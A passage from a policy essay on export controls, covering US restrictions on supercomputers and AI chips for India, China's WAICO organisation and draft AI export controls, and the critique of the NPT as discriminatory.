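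The negotiators kept the safeguards secret. The Christian Science Monitor reported a widespread belief that the United States had dropped its demands that Americans operate the computer and be allowed to make surprise inspections. India had opposed both demands as infringements of its sovereignty.

Indian accounts from the 1990s describe close supervision. Siddhartha lists conditions on "non-nuclear" use and "in situ surveillance" by US government officials. Martin and Raghuram write in *Fray over Cray*, a 1996 Indian magazine article, that the United States blocked the Cray's use for space and nuclear research and kept it under direct American security until 1994. These accounts don't necessarily contradict the earlier report, because officials already on site have little need for surprise inspections, and the two governments may have changed the terms before delivery.

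In May 1992 the Times of India reported that the centre had turned away engineers who tried to use the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The Indian press called this American highhandedness, while Cray Research cited it as evidence that the safeguards worked. A 1993 Washington Post article by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), reports both reactions.

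In a later template for supervision of this kind, the US government claimed a right to examine what foreigners computed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* sets out standard conditions for fast computers going to countries in a middle tier of risk. The buyer's security staff had to vet users, inspect programs where necessary, remove any programs that broke the licence and keep usage records for at least two years. American inspectors could arrive at short notice and analyse any program on the machine. Most commercial buyers only had to sign a certificate, and the template is not evidence of what India accepted in 1987.

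| | India's Cray, 1989 to 1994 | Standard plan for later exports | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | No nuclear or space research | No work on weapons of mass destruction or their missiles, among other uses | Licence for large-scale access by Chinese-owned customers |
| Who watches | US officials on site, by Indian accounts | The buyer's security staff, with US inspections | The data centre, which must know its customers |
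| US access to programs | Not public | Yes, during inspections | None required |
| Remote users | Not public | Only with US permission | Licence above 12,000,000 TPP |

Today's controls therefore intrude much less on the computing itself but reach many more machines. The Cray conditions also had a firmer basis in consent than the November 2026 rule, because the Indian government negotiated them and signed an agreement before the machine arrived.

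### The second Cray and PARAM

The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore also ordered a Cray, which Cray Research built in about 1990, but it never left the factory. Auerbach writes that the US government argued internally for two years over how to keep the machine away from weapons work, until India gave up in December 1992. Halan (1993), in *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers*, adds that Washington wanted to place Cray's staff at the institute and that India balked. Ahmed and Mazumdar, in the 1998 Indian newspaper report *Us Security Clampdown A Virus For Computer Majors*, attribute the failed sale to a performance ceiling that the United States set in 1991.

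Which account is right matters for the charge of denial. If the ceiling ended the sale, the United States refused to supply the computer, but if the argument over staff ended it, the United States was at least considering a sale on terms that India found humiliating. Indian complaints often treat refusal and humiliating terms as the same.

By then India had its own supercomputer. The government had founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in March 1988 and given it about $10 million. C-DAC linked many small, readily available processors to work on a problem together. It introduced the first PARAM in October 1991, and a later version, with 256 parallel processors, had a peak speed of about 6 billion operations a second. Auerbach calls this version 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, and gives its price as $350,000, compared with $10 million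 for the Cray. C-DAC had 14 buyers by 1993, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany.

The United States agreed to sell India's weather centre a Cray supercomputer five months before C-DAC existed, and delivered it. The usual Indian account of C-DAC's origins is too simple. Kuvelkar (2019), in *Supercomputing in India*, a C-DAC presentation, says that the United States denied India a supercomputer for weather forecasting and that India then set up C-DAC. The Better India, a popular website, gives much the same account. The US refusal to sell the larger model and its conditions on the smaller one probably helped C-DAC get funding, but Indian engineers were already working on parallel computing, and Siddhartha mentions a successful Indian experiment with it in 1986.

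The comparison with the Cray also makes PARAM look better than it was. Peak speed assumes that every processor is busy, and programs written for a Cray had to be adapted before they could run well on hundreds of small processors. Lokesh Bhasin, who had worked on moving the weather centre's program to PARAM and had since joined Cray's parent company, told Martin and Raghuram that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. Vijay Bhatkar, C-DAC's director, replied that PARAM had met the tests even though the program was meant for a Cray. Both men had machines to sell, so stronger evidence is that India's main nuclear research centre, which had built its own parallel computer, was also planning to buy a Cray in 1996.

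### The sanctions of 1998 and the waiver of 2008

American controls on computer exports already sorted countries into four tiers in the 1990s. India was in the third, with China and Pakistan, according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers*. Ahmed and Mazumdar report that from February 1998, American companies needed clearance for each fast computer they sold to India and 49 other countries, and the US government had to check on every machine after delivery. That spring, India's C-DAC unveiled the PARAM 10000, which Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998) describes as Asia's second-fastest computer.

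India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. The United States ended some aid, opposed many international loans to India and later added about 200 Indian organisations to the Entity List. Supporters of controls thought the United States had been too lax. In June 1998, the Wisconsin Project complained in *Made in America?* that an American supercomputer had gone to the Indian Institute of Science, which British officials listed as a buyer for India's missile programmes. That listing gave the concern some basis, although the institute was also a leading civilian university. President Bush lifted most of the sanctions in September 2001.

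India then began to accept some of the monitoring it had resisted. Prasad (2007), an Indian commentator, records that India let US Commerce Department officials make spot checks at organisations under its Department of Space and allowed an export-control attaché at the American embassy in New Delhi. The United States relaxed its controls in return.

In July 2005 Bush promised to seek full civil nuclear trade with India. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* explains that American law and the suppliers' group both restricted such trade because India had nuclear weapons but was not one of the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises. Congress changed the law in 2006, and in September 2008 the suppliers' group exempted India from its requirement for safeguards on every facility. India agreed to separate its civil and military programmes, put its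 civil reactors under safeguards and continue its pause in nuclear testing. Squassoni's *Looking Back* (2008) notes that the deal brought new notoriety to the 1978 Act, the law behind the Tarapur dispute.

The waiver helped India greatly. Its reactors were running at about half capacity in 2008, largely for lack of uranium, and output rose once it could import fuel. The suppliers got safeguards on more Indian reactors than before, but they dropped their main demand even though India had not joined the NPT or given up any weapons.

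### The cap of 2025 and the bargains of 2026

In 2018 the United States gave India the same favourable licensing status as its closest allies for many sensitive goods. Less than seven years later, the AI Diffusion Rule put India in the second tier, with a basic allowance of 50,000 H100s over three years. Including servers and cooling, those chips would need roughly 70 megawatts. That is about 5% of India's total data centre capacity, which *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (Kotasthane, 2026), a paper from an Indian policy institute, estimates at 1.5 gigawatts.

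India's electronics industry association expected little harm at first but worried about the effect on very large data centres. The Indian government chose to negotiate, and in February 2025 Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump agreed to draw up a plan for building American AI infrastructure in India. The Trump administration dropped the rule three months later. Kotasthane is not much reassured, because a country can't plan data centres around a policy that changes so quickly.

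In February 2026, the United States and India also issued a joint statement promising to increase trade in GPUs and other data centre equipment. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI, the same month. Neither arrangement promised India a particular number of chips. Kotasthane makes this point about Pax Silica, and urges India to use its membership to negotiate definite commitments on computing power and access to models.

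India joined the group, a selective one that might improve its own access to AI resources, during the AI summit it was hosting in New Delhi. At the summit, Modi argued for wide access on behalf of poorer countries, calling for AI to be "democratised", especially for the Global South. More than 80 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that mentioned a voluntary charter on wider access to AI resources but put no duty on any supplier. Indian ministers also promised to add 20,000 processors to the roughly 38,000 that the government's AI programme offered to researchers and companies at subsidised prices.

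The second approach has so far worked under the November 2026 rule, since India is not on the shipment list in IANS's *US targets China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). The Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) asks whether the restrictions on South-East Asia will benefit data centres planned by the Reliance and Adani groups.

The rule's remote-access controls do apply in India, and they may matter more there than the shipment list. Rhodium Group's October 2026 report *Hyperscaler Heaven?* finds that India is building computing power faster than Indian customers can use it, after investment commitments of more than $300 billion in a year. It predicted that Chinese developers would rent the spare capacity for as long as American rules allowed. Three weeks later BIS began to require licences for such rentals above about 760 H100s, so an Indian operator may once again need American permission before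 certain people can use a computer in India.

### Hierarchy or partnership

Siddhartha gives the bluntest version of the view that export controls maintain a hierarchy among countries. In this account, the West denied technology to the East during the Cold War, then turned the controls on the South when the war ended because it feared the South's economic and military rise. Siddhartha points out that the members of the control groups in 1995 were almost all white, with Japan as the main exception. In *An Indian Critique of U.S. Export Controls* (1994), the strategist Brahma Chellaney calls the controls unfair and ineffective, and argues that they were pushing India towards self-sufficiency in missiles and space rockets.

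Later events don't fit the racial part of this argument well. India joined three of the four main control groups between 2016 and 2018. It is still outside the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China has been the most prominent opponent of its membership. The part about power is better supported, because the controls still let countries that have a technology decide who else gets it, and India had no say in the 2025 cap.

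Supporters of partnership can point out that between 2004 and 2008 India accepted inspections and tighter export rules and received fuel and technology. Siddhartha would probably reply that Washington changed its mind only after India had built bombs and computers without help. His history of Indian supercomputing closes with the slogan "Strength respects strength". But Pakistan also tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and got no waiver, so strength alone wasn't enough, though it may have been necessary. India's large market, its better record on nuclear exports and American worries about China seem to have made the difference.

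The slogan explains the computer controls even less well. Siddhartha notes that the United States relaxed them markedly in October 1995, a few months after India began to require export licences for its own supercomputers. Johnston's history gives more weight to lobbying by American manufacturers and to the speed of ordinary computers, since desktops in the 1990s matched the supercomputers of the 1980s. The Clinton administration had already raised its threshold for what counted as a supercomputer about tenfold in 1993. These changes applied to many countries that had built nothing like PARAM.

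Kotasthane takes a position between the two camps, arguing that India should seek guaranteed access through Pax Silica and keep Huawei's chips out of its AI infrastructure for security reasons, but should not want American controls on China to succeed completely. Chinese companies release capable models that anyone can download, and these give India an alternative if American suppliers become unreliable. Kotasthane therefore advises India to stay out of any coalition that would restrict such releases. This seems the most realistic of the Indian positions, though it may be hard to maintain. Rhodium Group argues that a country can't stay neutral while hosting foreign computing power and deploying foreign models.

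### Whether denial delayed India or helped it

Technology denial delayed India's work in some fields and also led it to develop its own technology. The clearest delay was in nuclear power, where the Tarapur plant ran below capacity for years and other reactors later ran short of uranium. In rocketry, delay was followed by self-reliance. In 1993, under American pressure, Russia withdrew its promise to transfer the technology for a cryogenic upper-stage engine. India developed its own, but did not fly one successfully until 2014.

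The delay was shorter in computing. C-DAC had a machine on sale before the Bangalore deal collapsed, and the nuclear and defence laboratories that could not use the Cray built their own parallel computers. This was awkward for Washington, because a Cray in Bangalore would have come with conditions and probably with American supervisors, whereas India could use its own computers for weapons research without telling anyone. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project nevertheless told Auerbach that India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy, since a country's ability to make a weak weapon is no reason to sell it a stronger one. This is a fair defence of denial if the delay is worth the loss of oversight.

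India still relied on imported supercomputers after it began building its own. A computer from the nuclear research centre ran weather forecasts for years (Dhekne, *High Performance Computing for Weather Prediction*), but the weather centre bought more Crays in 2001, 2006 and 2017. In January 2018 India's two fastest supercomputers were Crays (Feldman 2018, *India installs multi petaflop supercomputers at two weather and climate centers*). The centre's current machine comes from the French company Bull and ranks 293rd in the world on the November 2026 TOP500 list (TOP500, *Arunika*). India has also continued its PARAM line, and the prime minister opened three new machines in September 2024 (Department of Science and Technology).

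PARAM always depended on foreign chips. The early models used British processors, and Computerworld's *India agency offers build to order supercomputer* reports that later ones used chips from the American companies Sun and IBM. C-DAC's achievement was to connect and program parts it could easily buy. The same method would not work if India were cut off from AI chips, because the United States now controls individual chips as well as finished computers. Kotasthane counts one commercial chip factory under construction in India, and the engineers who might design an alternative to Nvidia's hardware mostly work for foreign companies.

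## China's alternative programme and its own export controls

If India cannot rely on American suppliers, its main alternative is the models that Chinese companies release for anyone to download. Those releases now depend partly on China's government, which proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. Three months earlier, it had launched an international organisation that promises AI for everyone, offered as a replacement for US-run controls.

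### Three texts on equal access

Xi Jinping announced the first of the Chinese texts in October 2023, the day after the United States widened its chip controls. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, declares that all countries, whatever their size or political system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It doesn't mention chips, but it opposes forming "exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", presumably a reference to the United States.

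China took a milder version to the United Nations. It sponsored the General Assembly resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the United States supported, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The United States conceded little, because the resolution isn't binding, leaves out military AI, and encourages technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so a supplier can still refuse to sell.

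In July 2025 a conference in Shanghai published a longer text, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), which appears on the website of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the same conference, according to Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance*, but the plan doesn't mention such an organisation.

| Text | Equal access | Sovereignty | Monopolies and barriers | Inspection |
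|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 initiative | "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries" | Suppliers of AI should obey the laws of the countries they supply | Opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" | AI that people can review, monitor and trace, but nothing on inspecting states |
| 2024 UN resolution | "equal opportunities" in designing, developing and using AI | Mentions national needs and priorities, but not sovereignty | Asks for a non-discriminatory business environment | Nothing |
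| 2025 action plan | Help for the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI" | "respecting national sovereignty" | Wants countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" | Risk testing and traceable AI services, but nothing on inspecting states |

"Equal rules for all countries" could describe universal verification, but none of the three texts gives anyone the power to check whether a state complies. The 2025 plan comes closest to being useful for verification, because it proposes a common standard for computing power and platforms on which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. Inspectors would need an agreed unit to measure computing power, and TPP is an American one, but they would also need access to data centres, which a shared unit doesn't give them.

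The omission of inspections should not be given much weight, because statements of principle seldom include them. The US-sponsored UN resolution on AI of March 2024 doesn't include them either. The emphasis on sovereignty may matter more. It supports the complaint about US licensing power in Osaka, but a Chinese official could also cite it to keep foreign inspectors out of Shanghai.

### An organisation in Shanghai

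Li's proposal became the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) names Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil among them, so two of the five countries that now need US licences for chip shipments have joined the Chinese project. WAICO had 38 founding members by 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported that China had just become the first country to ratify the agreement. It needs three ratifications to enter into force.

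Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, reviews the agreement article by article. The organisation will match members that need AI with members that can supply it, coordinate technical standards, support open-source development and help countries train people. Magliveras does not list inspection among its functions. The agreement also limits the organisation to civilian AI, so its remit excludes the military uses that worry the US government.

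Members will decide by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting. If all 29 original signatories joined, 20 would form a quorum and 14 votes could carry a decision. (Magliveras says 13, which is slightly less than two-thirds of 20.) China therefore has no formal veto and other members could outvote it, whereas Malaysia has no vote in the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). China may still gain influence through money, since it is the host and the agreement allows voluntary contributions from governments and companies, subject to the members' approval.

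The organisation also departs from China's earlier position on the UN. The 2023 initiative supported talks on a governing institution "within the United Nations framework", and the 2025 plan called the UN "the main channel", but WAICO is outside the UN system. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, one of the experts CEIAS consulted, counts it among the parallel institutions that China is setting up under its own leadership. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, however, attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

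China's government promised in July to improve access to computing power, among other measures, according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). But Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, so for now China can share models with countries short of chips much more easily than it can supply them with hardware.

### Rare earths in foreign factories

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals whose uses include strong magnets for motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. On 9 October 2025 its commerce ministry announced export controls on these metals that closely resembled the American chip rules.

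Under these controls, a company outside China would need a Chinese licence to send certain goods from one foreign country to another. According to the law firm Freshfields, the requirement covered goods that came from China, were made with controlled Chinese technology, or contained Chinese rare earths worth at least 0.1% of their value. If a German factory sold a component with a rare-earth magnet for €10,000, Chinese material worth €10 would be enough to require a licence, compared with €2,500 under the usual American threshold.

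China's controls resembled American ones in other ways too. The law firm White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes an ownership test for subsidiaries and a presumption of denial for foreign military users. Chinese citizens needed approval to help with rare-earth mining or magnet production abroad, according to Clark Hill's *China Expands Export Controls on Rare Earths, Magnets, and High-Tech Materials*. In October 2022, the United States had put a similar restriction on Americans who help advanced Chinese chip factories.

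Beijing presented these measures partly as self-defence. On 29 September 2025, BIS extended its blacklists to companies at least half owned by listed firms. The Chinese trade scholar Cui points out in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* that China's announcements came ten days later. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) reports that a ministry spokesman cited both the American rule and the risk of diversion.

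The sequence explains when China acted better than it explains what the rules contain, because China had already written a power over foreign-made goods into its 2024 regulations on dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes that power as clearly inspired by the American rules, but notes that the Chinese version provides only that the ministry "may" require a licence. That wording lets officials leave most trade alone, but it makes it harder for a foreign company to know when it needs permission.

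China suspended the October measures from 7 November 2025 until 10 November 2026 while the two governments negotiated, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The United States also suspended its ownership rule for about a year. The Chinese provisions on foreign-made goods had been due to start in December 2025, so the suspension came before the German factory had to apply.

Other Chinese export controls that apply abroad did take effect. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and threatened to hold anyone in any country liable for passing Chinese supplies on, though it later suspended the ban. In April 2026 it put FN Herstal, a Belgian arms maker, and six other European entities on a restricted list. The listing also forbids people and organisations overseas to supply them with dual-use items from China, according to the Ministry of Commerce's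 *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on Adding Seven EU Entities to the Restricted Namelist* (2026).

China also collects information through its export licences. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials were asking applicants for rare earth licences for production details and confidential customer lists. A company could object to those requests for the same reasons the Osaka operator might object to naming its remote users.

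### The draft of October 2026

The proposed AI controls differ in that they would apply to technology transferred out of China. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. These controls would be closer to American controls on shipments from the United States than to those on computing power rented abroad.

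According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, central government work or critical infrastructure. It would also restrict exports of some methods of designing AI chips, for which exporters could apply for a licence. The fullest explanation is *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster. It mentions numerical markers such as more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), or performance among the world's top ten.

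The exemptions are wide. The controls exclude anything already public through open-source release or academic papers. Licences would be almost automatic for new open-source releases and for Chinese companies' own data centres abroad. Using a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface doesn't count as exporting it.

A hospital in Kuala Lumpur could download a published Chinese AI model, or pay to use a restricted one online, without any Chinese licence. But a Chinese company would need permission to install the full restricted model on the hospital's own servers, which the hospital might want in order to keep patients' records in Malaysia. The online exemption gives users easy access to restricted models while leaving the most valuable technology under the Chinese supplier's control.

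Until a final catalogue takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open releases and overseas licensing within a week, according to a state-media account quoted in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). This is a good sign for India's alternative, though two prominent Chinese AI developers are limited evidence.

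| | US chip controls | China's rare-earth rules of 2025 | China's AI draft of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach over foreign-made goods | Yes, through the foreign direct product rule | Yes, through Chinese materials or technology | No equivalent, since it covers technology leaving China |
| Minimum share of value | None for the remote-access control | 0.1% | Not relevant |
| Test of the customer | Headquarters of the company or its parent | Listed companies and their subsidiaries, and foreign military users | Mainly the technology, its training data and its use |
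| Treatment of countries | Some need licences that others don't | No country singled out | No country singled out for restriction, but easier terms for WAICO members |
| Use over a network | Licence above 12,000,000 TPP for Chinese-owned customers | Not relevant | Exempt |
| Status | In force | Suspended from November 2025 to November 2026 | Draft, with registration in the meantime |

### Beijing's explanation of the difference

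Chinese officials call the draft routine. The commerce ministry says that the draft targets no country and that the government has revised the catalogue several times since 2001. Chan (2026), in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, also reports official concern about "misuse and abuse". The post by 玉渊谭天 contrasts the two countries more sharply, saying that the United States sorts buyers by country and political camp, while China sets objective limits based on data, use and computing power.

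This argument has some merit. The draft treats similar conduct more consistently than the five-country list does, because a Malaysian company can find out whether a model took more than 10^26 operations to train but can't change its own nationality.

But the American record is more mixed than the post suggests. The AI Diffusion Rule also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, starting at the same 10^26 operations and exempting openly released models. Some Chinese criteria are also less objective than they look, because Chinese officials decide which data are sensitive, and a model can drop out of the world's top ten when someone else releases a better one.

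The planned help for WAICO members is harder to reconcile with the claim of neutrality. Under the draft, technology exports for joint projects among members would get extra support. Membership is open to all states, so the arrangement is less exclusive than the American first tier, but the organisation must approve each applicant. A country outside it would get worse terms for reasons unrelated to the risk of misuse.

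Security is only one purpose of the catalogue. Cui told Global Times that it protects China's economic and technological interests and stops its best technologies from being "cherry-picked" by other countries. The same draft covers solar cells, where China leads. If it is wrong for the United States to use export controls to keep its lead in chips, it is hard to see why China may use them to keep its lead in solar cells.

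### Talks with Washington in 2026

While pursuing its own programme, China also deals directly with the United States. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced an AI dialogue between the two countries and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help if an AI agent in one country damaged computers in the other and officials needed to establish quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. It relies on each side telling the truth, because neither gets the right to inspect anything.

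Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Joint guardrails suggest limits that both countries would accept, whereas either government could announce on its own that humans were in control.

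US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this commitment. If Bessent is right, the agreement is broader than the November 2024 one, in which Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement included a way to verify compliance.

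These talks are worth having, but they could easily break down. China suspended arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. The remote-access rule took effect in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, despite China's protests.

### What Chinese experts think of verification

Some of China's leading computer scientists have gone well beyond their government's texts. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, both work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In September 2024 they joined Western researchers in Venice for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The group called for research on how states could check developers' safety claims and, later, one another's, including declarations of large training runs. At a further meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, participants called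 for red lines that states could verify. These statements don't commit Beijing, but scientists this prominent are unlikely to sign them in defiance of their government.

玉渊谭天's post makes a narrower argument for independent checks. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one for dangers takes far fewer resources, so less advanced countries can judge the risks for themselves. This is true of models that testers can obtain, but not of those that a company or an army keeps secret, which is why verification proposals so often start with chips.

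The most developed Chinese doubts about monitoring come from nuclear arms control. Li Bin, a physicist at Tsinghua, has explained that a country with a small arsenal protects it partly by keeping others unsure how many weapons it has and where they are. A full count would therefore hurt China more than the United States. The argument applies fairly well to compute, because inspectors who counted the chips in Chinese data centres would show Washington how well its export controls had worked and which gaps to close next. China would have much less reason to hide those numbers if the controls weren't aimed at it.

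During talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in the 1990s, China opposed letting states use their own intelligence to trigger inspections, because this would favour the countries with the best satellites. The final text of 1996 allows such evidence but requires 30 of the 51 members of an executive council to approve an inspection. China and the United States have both signed the treaty but not ratified it. An American database of chip locations would be the same sort of intelligence, and Beijing would probably resist inspections based on it.

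China accepts inspections under some multilateral treaties. International inspectors have visited its declared chemical sites since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. So a rule against inspectors doesn't explain why its AI texts don't mention inspections.

### Unilateral control, or control of China

China's diplomatic texts, its acceptance of chemical inspections and the voting rules in Shanghai fit the view that it objects to any state unilaterally controlling technology beyond that state's borders. Its export controls fit much better with the view that it objects to being the target. China was ready to control a magnet shipped from Germany to France, and it already prohibits foreigners from passing certain items on to a Belgian company.

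China's legal complaints against others also fit the second reading. In August 2026 its justice ministry found that the European Union had exercised improper extraterritorial jurisdiction by seeking information across borders from Chinese entities in an investigation of the retailer JD.com, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen. So China doesn't make this charge only against the United States, but the entities affected were again Chinese.

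A defender of Beijing could answer that a country may oppose a practice and still use it in self-defence, as governments that favour free trade sometimes retaliate against tariffs. China often presents its measures this way. In June 2026 it restricted exports to 10 American entities in response to an American list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to China's Ministry of Commerce (2026). International law accepts some retaliation that would otherwise be unlawful, but only against the state that did the original wrong. The argument is therefore stronger for the restrictions on the 10 American entities than for the rare-earth rules, which would have bound companies in countries that had done nothing to China.

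China seems to object mainly to being the target, and to accept extraterritorial controls when it holds the materials other countries need. This makes Beijing a weaker spokesman for other countries, but it doesn't make the Osaka operator's complaint less valid. It may also make a bargain easier, because a government that rejected all such controls on principle could hardly trade them away. In November 2025, China and the United States each suspended a set of controls when the other did the same.

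## The discrimination critique of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and how far it applies to chips

China objects to being the target of chip controls, but the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 favors it. The treaty lets China and four other states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. Governments have called the treaty discriminatory for almost sixty years, and their complaint is far more detailed than any yet made about chips. Some researchers also see the treaty as a model for an agreement on AI.

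### Two classes of state

The NPT took effect in March 1970 and has 191 parties. The UN's disarmament office publishes its eleven short articles in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. These are the provisions that matter most to the critics:

| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other members |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not give the weapons to anyone or help other states make them | Must not make, receive or seek help in making them |
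| III | No duty to accept inspection | Must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use |
| IV | A right to peaceful nuclear energy, and a duty to help others share in it | The same |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament | The same |
| VIII | Each can veto an amendment | Can veto one only while on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency |
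| IX | Exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 | Did not |

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it is kept, and inspectors check that nobody has diverted any of it to weapons.

The treaty recognizes a state as a nuclear-weapon state only if it tested a bomb before the date in Article IX, so no other state can qualify unless the members amend the treaty. China qualified because it first tested a bomb in October 1964, a little over two years before the deadline. India first tested one in 1974, seven years after the deadline, so under the current terms it can join only by giving up its weapons, as South Africa did when it dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991.

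The non-nuclear states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for promises of peaceful nuclear technology in Article IV and disarmament talks in Article VI. They accepted this bargain for 25 years, and in 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely.

### Jaswant Singh's case against the treaty

The best-known attack on the treaty is *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998), published a few months after India's nuclear tests of May 1998. Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister who soon became foreign minister, wrote that India could not accept a system that "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots".

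Singh asked why deterrence should work for Western countries but not for India, which had fought wars with both China and Pakistan. If nuclear weapons make their owners safer, India has as good a claim to them as France. If they are too dangerous for India to have, it is hard to see why France should keep them. The treaty avoids this choice by classifying countries according to whether they had tested a nuclear weapon before a set date, which does not measure how responsible a government is or what threats it faces.

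Singh argued that the 1995 extension made matters worse by turning a temporary inequality into a permanent one. Singh claimed that India could otherwise have kept the option of building nuclear weapons without openly using it. This claim is hard to test because Singh also blamed Chinese nuclear help to Pakistan, which would have worried India under any treaty.

Singh's charge of "apartheid" covered protection by nuclear weapons as well as ownership of them. He pointed out that Japan, South Korea and Australia had none but were under American protection, and that a framework including four nuclear powers stretched "from Vancouver to Vladivostok", which left only Africa and southern Asia outside. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had a similar middle group. Most of the 18 countries that shared its first tier with the United States made no advanced AI chips but could get them because the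 US government trusted them.

The weakest part of Singh's argument is the remedy, because India's tests added India to the countries with bombs without changing any other country's status. An essay in the South Asian magazine Himal rejected the claim that India was fighting nuclear apartheid with an "anti-imperialist" bomb. It argued that India had become safer over the previous decade, and that the tests contradicted India's long-held view that nuclear deterrence was "abhorrent".

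### What the Non-Aligned states want

The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, makes a different case, although India helped to found it. At the treaty's review conference in April 2026, the movement's NPT members urged countries outside the treaty to join "as non-nuclear-weapon States" (Non-Aligned Movement, *Statement by the Republic of Uganda*, 2026), which for India would mean disarming. They also opposed nuclear trade with such countries unless those countries accepted full safeguards. By that standard, the waiver that India won from the nuclear suppliers in 2008 discriminated in India's favour.

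The Non-Aligned members agree with Singh that the treaty gives states unequal rights, but they want to end the inequality by disarming the five nuclear-weapon states. They say in their statement that non-proliferation "derives its legitimacy from the larger objective of nuclear disarmament". On this view, an unequal treaty is tolerable as a step toward an equal one, so it matters a great deal whether the five are actually disarming.

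Unequal inspection is a separate complaint, because it would remain even if everyone accepted that five states may have the bomb. A power station in Japan must admit IAEA inspectors, while one in the United States need not. In the committee on safeguards, the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) called on the five to accept full safeguards too. The movement's earlier working paper, *Safeguards* (2025), says such inspections could provide baseline data for disarmament and check that the five were not passing nuclear technology to countries outside the treaty. The same paper complains of leaks of confidential information about members' nuclear sites and of "unilaterally imposed prescriptions", and insists that countries' voluntary steps must not become legal duties.

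The third complaint is that the nuclear-weapon states have broken their promises, including those under Article IV. Indonesia's delegation, speaking on peaceful uses the same day, 4 May, called access to nuclear technology part of the "grand bargain" behind the treaty. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) in that committee objected to "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries, including through "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes".

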